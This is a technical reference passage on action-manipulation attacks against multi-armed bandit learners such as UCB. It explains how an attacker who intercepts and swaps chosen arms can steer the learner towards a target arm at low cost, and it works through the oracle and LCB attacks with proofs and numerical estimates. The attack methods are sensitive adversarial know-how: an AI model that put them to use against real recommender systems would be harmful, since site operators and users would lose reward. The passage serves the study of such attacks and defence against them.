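# Action-manipulation attacks on bandit learners

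## How a bandit learner learns, and what changes when another arm is played

An action-manipulation attack, which some papers call action poisoning, targets a program that learns by trial and error. When the program picks an action, the attacker replaces it with a different one before it takes effect. The attacker doesn't alter the environment's response to the replacement, but the program attributes that response to the action it originally picked. The theory of such attacks begins with the simplest kind of trial-and-error learner, the multi-armed bandit algorithm.

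### Arms, rewards and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a set of options, called arms, each of which returns a random reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, and refers to a gambler who must decide which of several machines to play next (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). Online services face much the same problem. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats the choice of a story for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem in which a click is the reward. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a bandit in full production use that picks the thumbnail for each video.

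Suppose a news site has three articles. Of the visitors who see article A, 60% click on it, compared with 40% for B and 20% for C. (Real click rates are far lower, but these are easier to calculate with.) The site does not know these rates. It shows each visitor one article, receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and does not learn how that visitor would have reacted to the other two. The articles are the arms, their click rates are the arms' mean rewards, and the scatter of individual rewards around those means is the noise. In the stochastic bandit problem, the version considered here, each arm has one fixed reward distribution and every reward is an independent draw from it.

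To find the best article the site has to spend some visitors on the worse ones, and regret adds up what that costs. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the best arm's mean and that of arm $i$, and $N_i(T)$ for the number of times the learner chooses arm $i$ in $T$ rounds. Then

$$R(T) = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)].$$

This is strictly the pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that is best on average, not the arm that happened to earn the most reward. The attack literature mostly uses this version. A site that picked articles at random would keep losing 0.2 clicks per visitor, or 200,000 over a million visitors. A learner is good only if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the loss per visitor shrinks towards zero.

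The best achievable growth is logarithmic. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the result for yes-or-no rewards such as clicks. Any learner that performs tolerably on every such problem must, in the long run, incur a regret of at least

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}\,\ln T,$$

where $\mu^*$ is the best mean and $\mathrm{kl}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can tell two click rates apart. For the three articles this works out at about $3.7 \ln T$, or some 50 clicks at a million visitors. A learner cannot escape the logarithm by giving up on B for good after a bad start, because on some other site B would be the best article and the first few visitors merely unrepresentative. It has to keep checking, ever more rarely.

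### The UCB rule

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, does this checking with a single formula. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, attack the following version. The learner first chooses each of the $K$ arms once. From then on, in each round $t$, it works out a score for every arm from the record so far,

$$U_i = \hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/N_i},$$

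and chooses the arm with the highest score. The first term, $\hat\mu_i$, is the observed mean: the average of all rewards recorded under arm $i$ so far. The second is a margin for uncertainty, and the sum is an optimistic estimate of what the arm might be worth. The margin shrinks as $N_i$, the number of times the learner has chosen the arm, goes up. It widens slowly with $\log t$, so an arm that the learner neglects becomes attractive again in the end. The constant $\sigma$ describes how noisy the rewards are: their tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the papers say "$\sigma^2$-sub-Gaussian"). For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 1/2$ is always enough. The factor 3 is one setting of a more general UCB rule in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) fixed it in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*,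 and later attack papers have mostly kept it.

On the news site, the position after 10,000 visitors might look like this:

| Article | Times chosen | Observed mean | Margin | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,550 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.647 |
| B | 350 | 0.40 | 0.243 | 0.643 |
| C | 100 | 0.20 | 0.455 | 0.655 |

The learner shows the next visitor article C. It has by far the worst record, but the learner has tried it so rarely that its optimistic estimate is the highest of the three.

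The same arithmetic explains the logarithmic regret. Once the margin of an inferior arm has fallen below half its gap $\Delta_i$, the learner will choose that arm again only if an observed mean is unusually far from the true mean. Solving $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N} < \Delta_i/2$ for $N$ shows that this takes about $36\sigma^2 \log t/\Delta_i^2$ choices of the arm. Multiplying by the loss per choice and adding a small allowance for these rare errors gives the bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove, $(36\sigma^2/\Delta_i)\ln T + 1.8$ for each inferior arm. For the news site, that is at most about 940 lost clicks in a million visitors, and another nine million visitors would add only about 155. The bound is about eighteen times the theoretical minimum, but both grow logarithmically.

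All of this depends on the rewards recorded under an arm having come from that arm. An attack also exploits how quickly UCB drops an arm once the arm's record looks poor.

UCB is the standard target in this literature, but not necessarily the standard choice in industry. The team behind the thumbnail system deployed Thompson sampling, which uses the current evidence to draw a random guess at each arm's value, then plays the arm with the highest guess. They did not test UCB, because their logs took too long to arrive. Applying a theorem about UCB to a system like theirs therefore requires further argument.

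### One attacked round

Suppose an attacker sits between the learner and the environment and sees every choice the learner makes and every reward that comes back. In round $t$ the learner chooses arm $I_t$, say article A. The attacker intercepts the choice and substitutes $I_t^0$, say article C. The visitor sees C and does not click, so the environment returns a genuine reward of 0, drawn from C's distribution, to both the attacker and the learner. Liu and Lai explain in *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the shorter of their two 2020 papers, that the learner is unaware of the attacker and still treats the reward as the result of $I_t$. It therefore records a 0 for article A.

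That single entry looks entirely ordinary, since four in ten visitors ignore A anyway. Over many rounds, though, the two parties build up different ledgers from the same rewards. The learner sorts them by the arm it chose, the attacker by the arm that was really played:

$$\hat\mu_i(t) = \frac{1}{N_i(t)}\sum_{s\le t:\,I_s=i} r_s, \qquad \hat\mu_i^0(t) = \frac{1}{N_i^0(t)}\sum_{s\le t:\,I_s^0=i} r_s.$$

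Here $N_i^0(t)$ counts the rounds in which the environment received arm $i$. Suppose the learner chooses A a hundred times, the attacker swaps in C on fifty of those occasions, and clicks arrive exactly at their average rates:

| Article | Learner's ledger | Attacker's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 showings, 40 clicks: 0.40 | 50 showings, 30 clicks: 0.60 |
| C | no showings | 50 showings, 10 clicks: 0.20 |

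The attacker now has sound estimates of two articles, while the learner wrongly estimates article A's click rate at 0.40, which is the true rate of B. This figure is A's apparent mean, the value the arm appears to have for the learner during the attack. Liu and Lai show that, within a margin for noise, an arm's apparent mean equals the average of the true means of the arms the attacker played when the learner chose it, which can include the arm itself.

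They call the difference between the ledgers an "information gap", and every later attack in this literature depends on it. The attacker is in effect a second bandit learner, who collects data at the first one's expense and labels them correctly. How far can it trust its own ledger at a given moment? Jun and colleagues had already proved the bound that answers this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, correctly recorded means stay within

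$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2 K N^2}{3\delta}}$$

of the true means, for all arms and all rounds at once, where $N$ is the number of rewards behind the mean in question. With three arms and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin on the news site is about 0.098 after 1,000 plays of an article and 0.034 after 10,000. Subtracting it from the observed mean gives a lower confidence bound, a pessimistic estimate that mirrors UCB's optimistic one. An attacker who wants to know which arm might be the worst has a natural use for such a number.

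The model assumes that the attacker can already change which arm is played. In the journal version of the longer paper, Liu and Lai explain that large systems make decisions, collect rewards and update their policies in different places on a network, so an attacker could intercept and alter the data packets sent between them. The attack on the news site also requires the site to log the article its algorithm chose. If it logged the article that reached the visitor's screen instead, its record of which article produced each reward would be correct.

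### What the attacker wants, pays and knows

The attacker wants the learner to choose a target arm in almost every round. Jun and colleagues studied reward poisoning, in which the attacker alters the reward after the learner plays an arm. They defined an attack as successful if the learner chooses the target arm in $T - o(T)$ rounds, where $o(T)$ is any quantity that grows more slowly than $T$. Recent work, such as *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025), also requires the attack cost to be $o(T)$.

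For action manipulation, Liu and Lai define the attack cost as the number of swaps, or rounds in which $I_t^0 \ne I_t$. Every swap counts the same, whichever arms are involved. Without a limit on cost, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could have article B shown to every visitor by overriding the learner in every round. The cost of that attack would grow in proportion to the traffic. To keep the number of swaps low, the attacker has to change the learner's reward estimates so that the learner keeps choosing B and the attacker seldom needs to step in.

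The victim's loss is far larger than this attack cost. If B is the target and the attack succeeds, nearly every visitor sees an article that averages 0.2 fewer clicks per visitor than the best one. Across one million visitors, the site loses nearly 200,000 clicks, whereas UCB would have lost fewer than a thousand without an attacker. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes the attacker's goal as causing linear regret for the learner at sublinear cost to the attacker.

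How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. A white-box attacker knows the environment, which in a bandit problem means the true mean of every arm. A black-box attacker must infer the means from the choices and rewards it observes. The terms come from a later paper, Liu and Lai (2021), *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, which also uses them to describe knowledge of the learner. There, a white-box attacker may also know the learner's algorithm or its past policies, and a black-box attacker knows neither. By that stricter standard, the bandit attacker of 2020 falls between the two. It does not know the means, but it knows the noise level $\sigma$, and the guarantee on its attack cost holds under the assumption that the learner runs UCB.

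### Where the threat model came from

Before arm-swapping attacks were studied, Jun and colleagues introduced an attacker who sits between the learner and the environment and alters the rewards. In 2018 they showed, with a news recommender among their examples, that this attacker could steer UCB and one other common algorithm while the total change to the rewards grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A year later, Liu and Shroff showed that the attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner runs. They also pointed out that existing bandit algorithms built to tolerate corrupted rewards assumed that the adversary must commit to its corruption before the learner chooses an arm. An attacker who sees the choice first is much more dangerous, and an attacker who swaps arms has to see the choice before replacing it.

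Liu and Lai's two 2020 papers kept this arrangement but had the attacker change the arm instead of the reward. Liu and Lai consider this attack harder to carry out, since the attacker can no longer set the reward to any value it likes and is limited to the rewards that real arms produce. They cite experiments from as early as 2017 that tampered with actions in deep reinforcement learning. Their 2020 papers added a proof that a small number of swaps suffices. Action poisoning has since become a standard category. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which studies a different kind of attack, lists it beside reward and context poisoning in its survey of attacks on bandits that use context.

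Action swaps also share a weakness with reward poisoning, the older attack model. Zeng and colleagues object that no outsider can overwrite the genuine ratings of thousands of restaurant customers round after round, and that a real attacker would register fake accounts and post invented reviews. Their objection is to reward poisoning, but it applies at least as strongly to swaps. Fake accounts do not help an attacker change which restaurant the app shows a real customer. To do that, the attacker needs access inside the system, between the decision and the screen, and has to watch every round even if it acts in only a few.

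## What swapping arms can achieve when their rewards are known

An attacker who knows which arm is worst can swap it in whenever the learner chooses a non-target arm, and leave the choice unchanged when the learner chooses the target arm. Liu and Lai call this the oracle attack. They consider it trivial for an attacker who knows the arms' mean rewards and impractical for any other, and use it as a benchmark for an attacker who has to find the worst arm while attacking. It also shows the limits of swapping, since an attacker with less knowledge can do no better.

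### The range of apparent means

Apart from noise, an arm's apparent mean under swapping is an average of the arms' true means, so it cannot fall below the lowest true mean or rise above the highest. For example, if the worst article on a news site gets clicks from 20% of visitors, an attacker cannot make another article appear to get clicks from only 10%.

The attacker has a strong reason not to replace the target arm. In a successful attack the learner chooses the target in almost every round, so replacing it each time would take almost $T$ swaps. Jun and colleagues rejected raising the target's rewards, the equivalent move in reward poisoning, for the same reason. Swaps have a further drawback, because even if the attacker replaced the target with the best arm every time, the target's apparent reward would only match the best arm's and never exceed it.

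If the attacker leaves pulls of the target arm alone, the learner observes rewards with the target's true mean. The attacker can make the other arms look as bad as the worst arm, but no worse. Without changing pulls of the target, the attacker can therefore make it look strictly better than every other arm if and only if its true mean is above the lowest mean.

Looking best is also enough. During the oracle attack every non-target arm returns rewards from the worst arm's distribution, while the target returns its own. From the learner's side this is an ordinary stochastic bandit problem in which the target happens to be the best arm. A learner with sublinear regret on all such problems has sublinear regret on this one. Each non-target choice adds the same amount to that regret, so

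$$\mathbb{E}[\text{non-target choices}] = \frac{R'(T)}{\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $R'(T)$ is the learner's regret on the altered problem. Jun and colleagues used this reasoning for an attacker who lowers rewards, and it carries over to swaps.

The argument applies beyond UCB, including to Thompson sampling wherever that algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee. It also implies that attacking a more efficient learner takes fewer swaps, because the learner chooses arms that look bad less often, and the attacker needs to swap only those choices. The attacker doesn't need to know the arms' means, only which arm is worst. Any arm worse than the target would also work as the replacement, but the attack would take more swaps.

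Liu and Lai extend their attack to a set of acceptable targets, provided the set excludes the worst arm. The oracle attack also works when the set includes the worst arm, as long as it contains at least one better arm. The attacker can still redirect every choice outside the set to the worst arm, and the learner will settle on the best arm in the set.

### Three arms and a million rounds

Suppose three arms have true means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the attacker wants the learner to choose the middle arm. The oracle attack changes the apparent means to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2.

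UCB keeps returning to a non-target arm until that arm's optimistic estimate has fallen to the target's. The target's own margin is tiny after nearly a million choices, so this happens when $0.2 + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T/N} \approx 0.5$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{0.3^2} = \frac{9\times 0.01\times 13.8}{0.09} \approx 14.$$

| True mean | Arm played when chosen | Apparent mean | Times chosen without attack | Times chosen under attack | Swaps |
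|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | worst | 0.2 | 999,989 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.5 (target) | target | 0.5 | 8 | 999,972 | 0 |
| 0.2 | worst | 0.2 | 3 | 14 | 0 |

When the learner chooses the worst arm, the attacker has nothing to change, so the whole attack takes about 14 swaps. UCB loses roughly 400,000 units of reward over the million rounds, compared with about five without an attack.

The figure of 14 is an estimate of the typical count. The looser regret bound in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey allows about 55 choices of each inferior arm here. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) showed in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* that the typical count can be predicted much more closely for a version of UCB that uses $\log T$ in place of $\log t$ throughout, with normally distributed noise. In their analysis, the arms end the run with nearly equal optimistic estimates, which determines how often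 the learner chooses each one. Because an arm's average is based on only 14 rewards, noise can still move the count by a few in either direction.

The target's own margin matters more when the target is barely better than the worst arm. With a target mean of 0.21 instead of 0.5, the simple formula gives about 12,400 swaps, while the balance that Han and colleagues describe gives about 10,000. Either way, the attacker now swaps arms in around 1% of all rounds, because the number of swaps grows with the inverse square of the gap between the target and the worst arm. The attacker cannot widen that gap by swapping arms. In reward poisoning, the attacker chooses a gap $\Delta_0$, and Jun and colleagues bound the number of times the learner chooses each non-target arm by $2 + 9\sigma^2\log T/\Delta_0^2$.

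The number of swaps the attacker needs does not depend on the best arm's mean of 0.9. If that mean had been 0.51, the attacker would still have needed 14 swaps, though the victim would have lost far less. The attacker also gains nothing by swapping less often. Replacing the best arm just 60% of the times the victim chooses it would lower its apparent mean to 0.48, but UCB takes thousands of choices to separate 0.48 from 0.5, and the attacker would have to keep swapping through most of them.

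Liu and Lai simulated the oracle attack in the journal version of their longer paper. They used ten arms, including a target with a mean of 0.6 and a worst arm with a mean of 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 trials of ten million rounds each. The attack was limited to 2,000 swaps, and it drew UCB away from the best arm and made its regret grow linearly. If $\sigma$ was 0.1, as in their first experiment, the attack needed fewer than 50 swaps according to the formula above.

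### When the target is the worst arm

When the target is the worst arm, the oracle attack can produce only a tie. Liu and Lai's Theorem 2 addresses this case and covers every possible pattern of swaps against UCB. In their conference paper and the preprint of the longer one, the theorem applies to attackers whose attack cost is at most of order $\log T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for $\delta < 1/2$, no such attacker can keep the number of non-target choices below order $T^\alpha$, for any $\alpha < 9/(64K)$. The theorem does not depend on what the attacker knows, so knowing the means does not help.

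The proof starts from the floor on apparent means. Suppose that late in the run the learner chooses the target, even though it has chosen another arm $i$ far less often. Arm $i$'s apparent mean is at least the target's true mean, and its margin, $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$, is wide. The target can have the higher score only if something offsets that margin.

Liu and Lai divide the margin into quarters. If $N_i$ is less than a sixteenth of the target's count, the target's own margin makes up at most one quarter. Unlucky rewards under arm $i$ make up at most another quarter, and lucky rewards under the target at most one more, provided that $N_i$ is also below a constant times $t^{9/(64K)}$. The remaining quarter must come from swaps that raise the target's apparent mean. But an attacker that makes only about $\log T$ swaps can raise that mean by at most about $\log T$ divided by the number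 of times the learner has chosen the target. Once the learner has chosen the target in most rounds, this is far too little to make up the remaining quarter, so arm $i$ cannot have such a small count.

The exponent comes entirely from the allowance for luck. The rewards recorded under one arm may come from up to $K$ different arms, so Liu and Lai's bound on the combined noise contains a factor $K$. This loosens the bound and makes the exponent smaller. With ten arms, $9/(64K)$ is about 0.014. At ten million rounds $T^{0.014}$ is about 1.25, so the theorem guarantees roughly one non-target choice, constants aside. $T^{9/(64K)}$ does not overtake $\log T$ until $T$ is near $10^{187}$ with ten arms or $10^{42}$ with three, and neither is a practical number of rounds.

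In the journal version, Liu and Lai changed the theorem to state only that $\alpha \le 1$. In the revised proof, they try to show that non-target choices grow in proportion to $T$, a much stronger claim, but they still rely on the old noise bound. One step concludes that the learner chooses the worst arm at most on the order of $(\log T)^{64K/9}$ times. For ten arms and ten million rounds, this bound is about $10^{86}$, so it does not restrict the attacker. It falls below $T$ only at the same $10^{187}$ rounds.

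The obstacle still exists in runs of ordinary length, as this reference's own calculation with the UCB rule shows. The calculation ignores noise in the averages and uses ten arms with means of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $T = 10^7$, as in Liu and Lai's first experiment. If the target is the arm at 0.2, the oracle attack has to swap the eight better arms about 145 times each, or about 1,160 times in all.

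The same 1,160 swaps would not be enough if the attacker's target were the arm at 0.1. Suppose the learner did choose this arm in nearly all ten million rounds. Even if the attacker used every swap to replace the target with the best arm, the target's apparent mean would rise by only 0.0001. The target's margin would add another 0.0004, for an optimistic estimate of 0.1005. Every other arm has an apparent mean of at least 0.1, so UCB would keep returning to each of them until that arm's margin fell below 0.0005. That would take about six million choices for each of the nine other arms, but the run has only ten million rounds in total.

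### The price of promoting the worst arm

More swaps overcome the obstacle. The attacker can begin by redirecting every non-target choice to the target, which is now the worst arm, so that all ten arms appear to have a mean of 0.1. UCB splits its choices roughly evenly among tied arms. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2021) shows that two identical arms each receive about half the rounds, and *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) finds that UCB chooses arms with close means equally often in the long run. With ten arms, UCB would choose the target in a tenth of the rounds, and the attacker would have to make swaps in the other nine tenths.

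The attacker can break the tie by occasionally playing the best arm when the learner chooses the target. Liu and Lai analyse this two-part attack in the journal version and derive a lower bound on the number of swaps it needs. Replacing the target often adds many swaps, but replacing it too rarely leaves it barely ahead, so the learner keeps trying the other arms and the attacker has to swap those choices. The smallest total in their formula grows as $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, although their text gives the power of the logarithm as 2/3. They prove the bound only for $T$ above $(\pi^2K^2/12\delta)^4$. With ten arms and $\delta = 0.05$, this threshold is more than seven trillion rounds, whereas their simulations ran for ten million.

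For a run of that length the cost has to be estimated in another way, and the following estimate is again this reference's own. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and the worst arm, and let the attacker replace the target with the best arm in a small fraction $p$ of the target's choices. The target's apparent mean rises by $p\Delta$ above the others. UCB then chooses each of the other $K-1$ arms about $9\sigma^2\log T/(p\Delta)^2$ times, and the attacker swaps all of those choices. The total cost is

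$$C(p) \approx pT + (K-1)\,\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{(p\Delta)^2}.$$

The number of swaps is smallest at $p = \left(18(K-1)\sigma^2\log T/(\Delta^2T)\right)^{1/3}$, where it equals $\tfrac{3}{2}pT$ and grows as $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors. For the ten arms above and ten million rounds, the best $p$ is about 1.5%. The attacker then replaces the target about 148,000 times and the other nine arms about 74,000 times combined, for a total of roughly 222,000 swaps, or 2.2% of all rounds.

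| Rounds | Swaps, target mean 0.2 | Swaps, target mean 0.1 (worst arm) | Share of rounds for the worst arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 830 | 9,200 | 9.2% |
| $10^7$ | 1,160 | 222,000 | 2.2% |
| $10^9$ | 1,490 | 5.2 million | 0.5% |

The estimate assumes that the learner runs UCB with the factor $3\sigma$ and that the attacker is active from the start and knows all the means and the run length $T$. An attacker who did not know $T$ would have to lower $p$ gradually. The calculation uses typical rather than guaranteed counts and ignores the target's own margin. Including that margin, as Han and colleagues do, lowers the middle figure for the worst arm by about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the rewards recorded under the target are no noisier than usual, although occasional rewards from the best arm, which are 0.9 higher on average, add scatter. The attacker can limit this scatter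 by spacing its swaps evenly, making one about every 68 times the learner chooses the target.

Liu and Lai's lower bound is consistent with the estimate. At $10^{13}$ rounds, where their condition holds, the bound requires at least 170 million swaps, and the formula for $C(p)$ gives about 2.7 billion.

The two-part attack succeeds by the usual definition even when the target is the worst arm, because the learner chooses the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Its cost is sublinear, so it also meets the stricter standard that Zeng and colleagues apply. Liu and Lai conclude that no effective attack exists in this case, which is true if "effective" means a logarithmic cost. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) puts the cost of promoting an arm that is worst in most situations at up to order $T$, but the calculation suggests that the cost is much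 lower for the plain bandit. A similar limit on the worst choice applies to attacks on reinforcement learning.

An attacker who only wants to do damage has little reason to target the worst arm. Over ten million rounds, steering the learner to the arm with a mean reward of 0.2 takes about 1,160 swaps and reduces the victim's reward by about 8 million units. Targeting the worst arm reduces it by about one million more but requires almost 200 times as many swaps. The limit protects a learner mainly against an attacker with a particular interest in the worst arm, such as a seller whose product has the lowest click rate on the site.

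## How an attacker finds the worst arm while attacking

An attacker who does not know the arms' means can still come close to the oracle attack, because in every round it can record the reward and the arm that actually produced it. Liu and Lai's LCB attack, named after the lower confidence bound it uses, relies on these records to look for the worst arm while misleading the learner.

### The replacement rule

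The attacker does not interfere with UCB's $K$ opening rounds, which give it one genuine reward from every arm. After that it leaves the target arm alone whenever the learner chooses it. When the learner chooses any other arm, the attacker plays

$$I_t^0 = \arg\min_i \left\{ \hat\mu_i^0 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N_i^0}\log\frac{\pi^2 K (N_i^0)^2}{3\delta}} \right\},$$

where $\hat\mu_i^0$ and $N_i^0$ are the mean and the number of plays in the attacker's ledger up to the previous round. The square root is the error margin from Jun and colleagues, and $\delta$ is the chance of error that the attacker accepts. The odd-looking constants spread this chance over all arms and all possible counts. Each arm gets a share of $\delta/K$, and after $N$ plays the margin for that arm fails with probability at most $6\delta/(\pi^2KN^2)$. Since the sum of $1/N^2$ over all $N$ is $\pi^2/6$, the shares add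 up to $\delta$.

The rule is the reverse of UCB. The attacker assumes each arm is as bad as the data allow and plays the one with the smallest lower bound. An arm's bound can be the smallest because its rewards really are low, which is what the attack needs, or because the attacker has hardly tried it. Playing a barely tested arm narrows its margin, so its lower bound rises towards its true mean and another arm then has the smallest bound. The worst arm's lower bound also rises, but as long as the margins hold, it never passes that arm's true mean. Eventually every other arm's lower bound stays above that mean.

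### Eleven rounds with four arms

A small invented run shows the rule at work. Take arm A with a mean of 0.9, the target B with 0.5, C with 0.3 and D with 0.2, and let $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Suppose the four opening rewards are 0.93, 0.46, 0.22 and 0.31. Chance has made D, the worst arm, look better than C. With one reward per arm the attacker's margin is 0.334, and the run continues like this:

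| Round | Learner chooses | Lower bound of C | Lower bound of D | Attacker plays | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | −0.114 | −0.024 | C | 0.33 |
| 6 | A | 0.011 | −0.024 | D | 0.18 |
| 7–9 | B (target) | 0.011 | −0.019 | B | 0.53, 0.51, 0.48 |
| 10 | D | 0.011 | −0.019 | D | 0.20 |
| 11 | A | 0.011 | 0.002 | D | 0.15 |

The lower bounds of A and B stay well above those of C and D throughout. In round 5 the attacker plays C, the arm with the lowest reward so far. This reward is higher than before and the margin shrinks, so C's lower bound rises above D's. The attacker switches to D in round 6 and stays with it. After round 11 it estimates D's mean at 0.21, close to the true value. By then the learner has recorded rewards of 0.93, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.15 for arm A, an average of 0.40, and in round 12 it returns to the target arm.

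An attacker who always played the arm with the lowest observed mean would probably have got stuck on C. After round 5, C still has the lowest mean, at 0.275 compared with 0.31 for D. More plays would bring C's average to about 0.30, just below D's single, unusually high reward, so the attacker would have no reason to try D again. The attack would still succeed because C is worse than the target, but C's gap from the target is smaller than D's, which would raise the number of swaps by a factor of about 2.25. If the attacker had got stuck on an arm better than the target, the attack would have failed.

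Round 10 needs no swap, because the learner chooses the arm that the attacker wants to play. Liu and Lai nevertheless set the attack cost equal to the number of times the learner chooses a non-target arm. This overcounts swaps as they define them, so their bounds on the cost are valid but slightly too high.

### Why the learner returns to the target

Liu and Lai prove that the learner chooses non-target arms only on the order of $\log T$ times. In what follows, $g_j$ is the amount by which arm $j$'s mean exceeds the worst arm's, and $g$ is this gap for the target arm. The proof starts from a bound by Jun and colleagues, which guarantees that the attacker's records are accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$.

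This accuracy limits how often the attacker can play the wrong replacement. Suppose it replaces a non-target choice with arm $j$, which is not the worst. Then $j$'s lower bound must be below that of the worst arm, and hence below the worst arm's true mean. But $j$'s lower bound is at most two margins below $j$'s own true mean, one for the error in the observed mean and one that the attacker subtracts. Two margins must therefore exceed $g_j$, and this can happen only while

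$$N_j^0 < \frac{8\sigma^2}{g_j^2}\log\frac{\pi^2Kt^2}{3\delta}.$$

For arm C in the example, $g_j$ is 0.1, and the margin falls below 0.05, half of $g_j$, after about 120 plays. From then on, the attacker cannot mistake C for the worst arm. The attacker can rule out an arm far above the worst much sooner.

The next step concerns the learner's ledger. The rewards under a non-target arm $i$ come mostly from the worst arm, with a few from the attacker's tests of other arms. Each test of arm $j$ adds an average excess of $g_j$, and the number of tests is at most of order $1/g_j^2$, so the total excess due to $j$ is of order $1/g_j$. Noise adds a further error. To bound it, Liu and Lai sort the rewards under arm $i$ by the arm that really produced them, apply a margin to each of the $K$ groups and add the groups up. The result is

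$$\hat\mu_i \le \mu_{\text{worst}} + \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\ne\text{worst}}\frac{8\sigma^2}{g_j}\log\frac{\pi^2Kt^2}{3\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2K\sigma^2}{N_i}\log\frac{\pi^2N_i^2}{3\delta}}.$$

Both additions shrink as $N_i$ grows, so the more times the learner chooses arm $i$, the less that arm's observed mean can exceed the worst arm's.

The target's score does not sink in this way. Its recorded rewards are genuine, and UCB's margin of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$ is at least as wide as the possible error in its observed mean once $t$ reaches $(\pi^2K/3\delta)^{2/5}$. With ten arms and $\delta = 0.05$, that is round 14. After that the target's optimistic estimate is never below its true mean. For the learner to choose arm $i$ instead, the two additions above and UCB's own margin for arm $i$ must together exceed the target's gap $g$. In compact form,

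$$g < \frac{a}{\sqrt{N_i}} + \frac{b}{N_i},$$

where $a$ combines UCB's margin with the noise,

$$a = 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T} + \sqrt{2K\sigma^2\log\frac{\pi^2T^2}{3\delta}},$$

and $b$ is the total excess from the attacker's tests,

$$b = \sum_{j\ne\text{worst}}\frac{8\sigma^2}{g_j}\log\frac{\pi^2KT^2}{3\delta}.$$

Solving for $N_i$ and adding up the $K-1$ non-target arms gives Theorem 1. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the attack cost is at most

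$$\frac{K-1}{4g^2}\left(a+\sqrt{a^2+4gb}\right)^2.$$

### What the gaps do to the cost

Liu and Lai's Corollary 1 reduces this to an order of magnitude:

$$O\!\left(\frac{K\sigma^2\log T}{g^2}\left(K+\sum_{j\ne\text{worst}}\frac{g}{g_j}+\sqrt{K\sum_{j\ne\text{worst}}\frac{g}{g_j}}\right)\right).$$

The bound on the number of actions the attacker changes grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and the square of the noise level. The target's gap $g$ has the strongest effect, as it does in the oracle attack. The other gaps $g_j$ determine how hard the worst arm is to find. The closer an arm is to the worst, the more it adds to the bound, because the attacker needs more plays to rule it out.

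This last effect comes largely from the way the bound is proved. If two arms tie for worst, one of the gaps is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Yet an attacker who confuses the two loses nothing, because both have the same mean reward, and confusing two nearly tied arms does little harm. In Liu and Lai's main simulation setting, lowering the mean of the 0.3 arm to 0.101 would raise the bound from about 27,000 swaps to about 355,000, even though the attacker would then have a second arm almost as bad as the worst.

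The figure of 27,000 comes from putting the paper's own numbers into Theorem 1. Over ten million rounds, with the ten arms and the noise level from the earlier oracle calculation, the target at 0.2 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 27,201 swaps, or 0.27% of all rounds. It holds with a probability of at least 90%. In shorter runs it guarantees much less. At 100,000 rounds it is about 20,400 swaps, a fifth of the run, and at 10,000 rounds it exceeds the number of rounds. Most of the total comes from allowances in the proof:

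| Terms included | Choices per non-target arm | All nine arms |
|---|---|---|
| UCB's margin | 145 | 1,306 |
| UCB's margin and noise | 1,524 | 13,713 |
| UCB's margin, noise and the attacker's tests | 3,022 | 27,201 |

The top row shows the count for the oracle attack if noise caused no mistakes. It includes 145 choices of the worst arm, which would need no swap. The rest are the 1,160 swaps calculated earlier.

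Two changes to the proof, worked out for this reference, reduce the bound to about 5,500. The first removes a factor of $K$ from inside the square root in the noise term. Liu and Lai include this factor to allow for the rewards under an arm being split evenly among all $K$ sources. It is unnecessary because the attacker picks the replacement before the reward is drawn, so the noise in each reward has mean zero whatever came before. Standard bounds for such sequences, known as martingale differences, apply to all the rewards under an arm together, without sorting them by source. The noise term in $a$ becomes $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\log(\pi^2KT^2/3\delta)}$, which lowers $a$ from 3.90 to 2.08.

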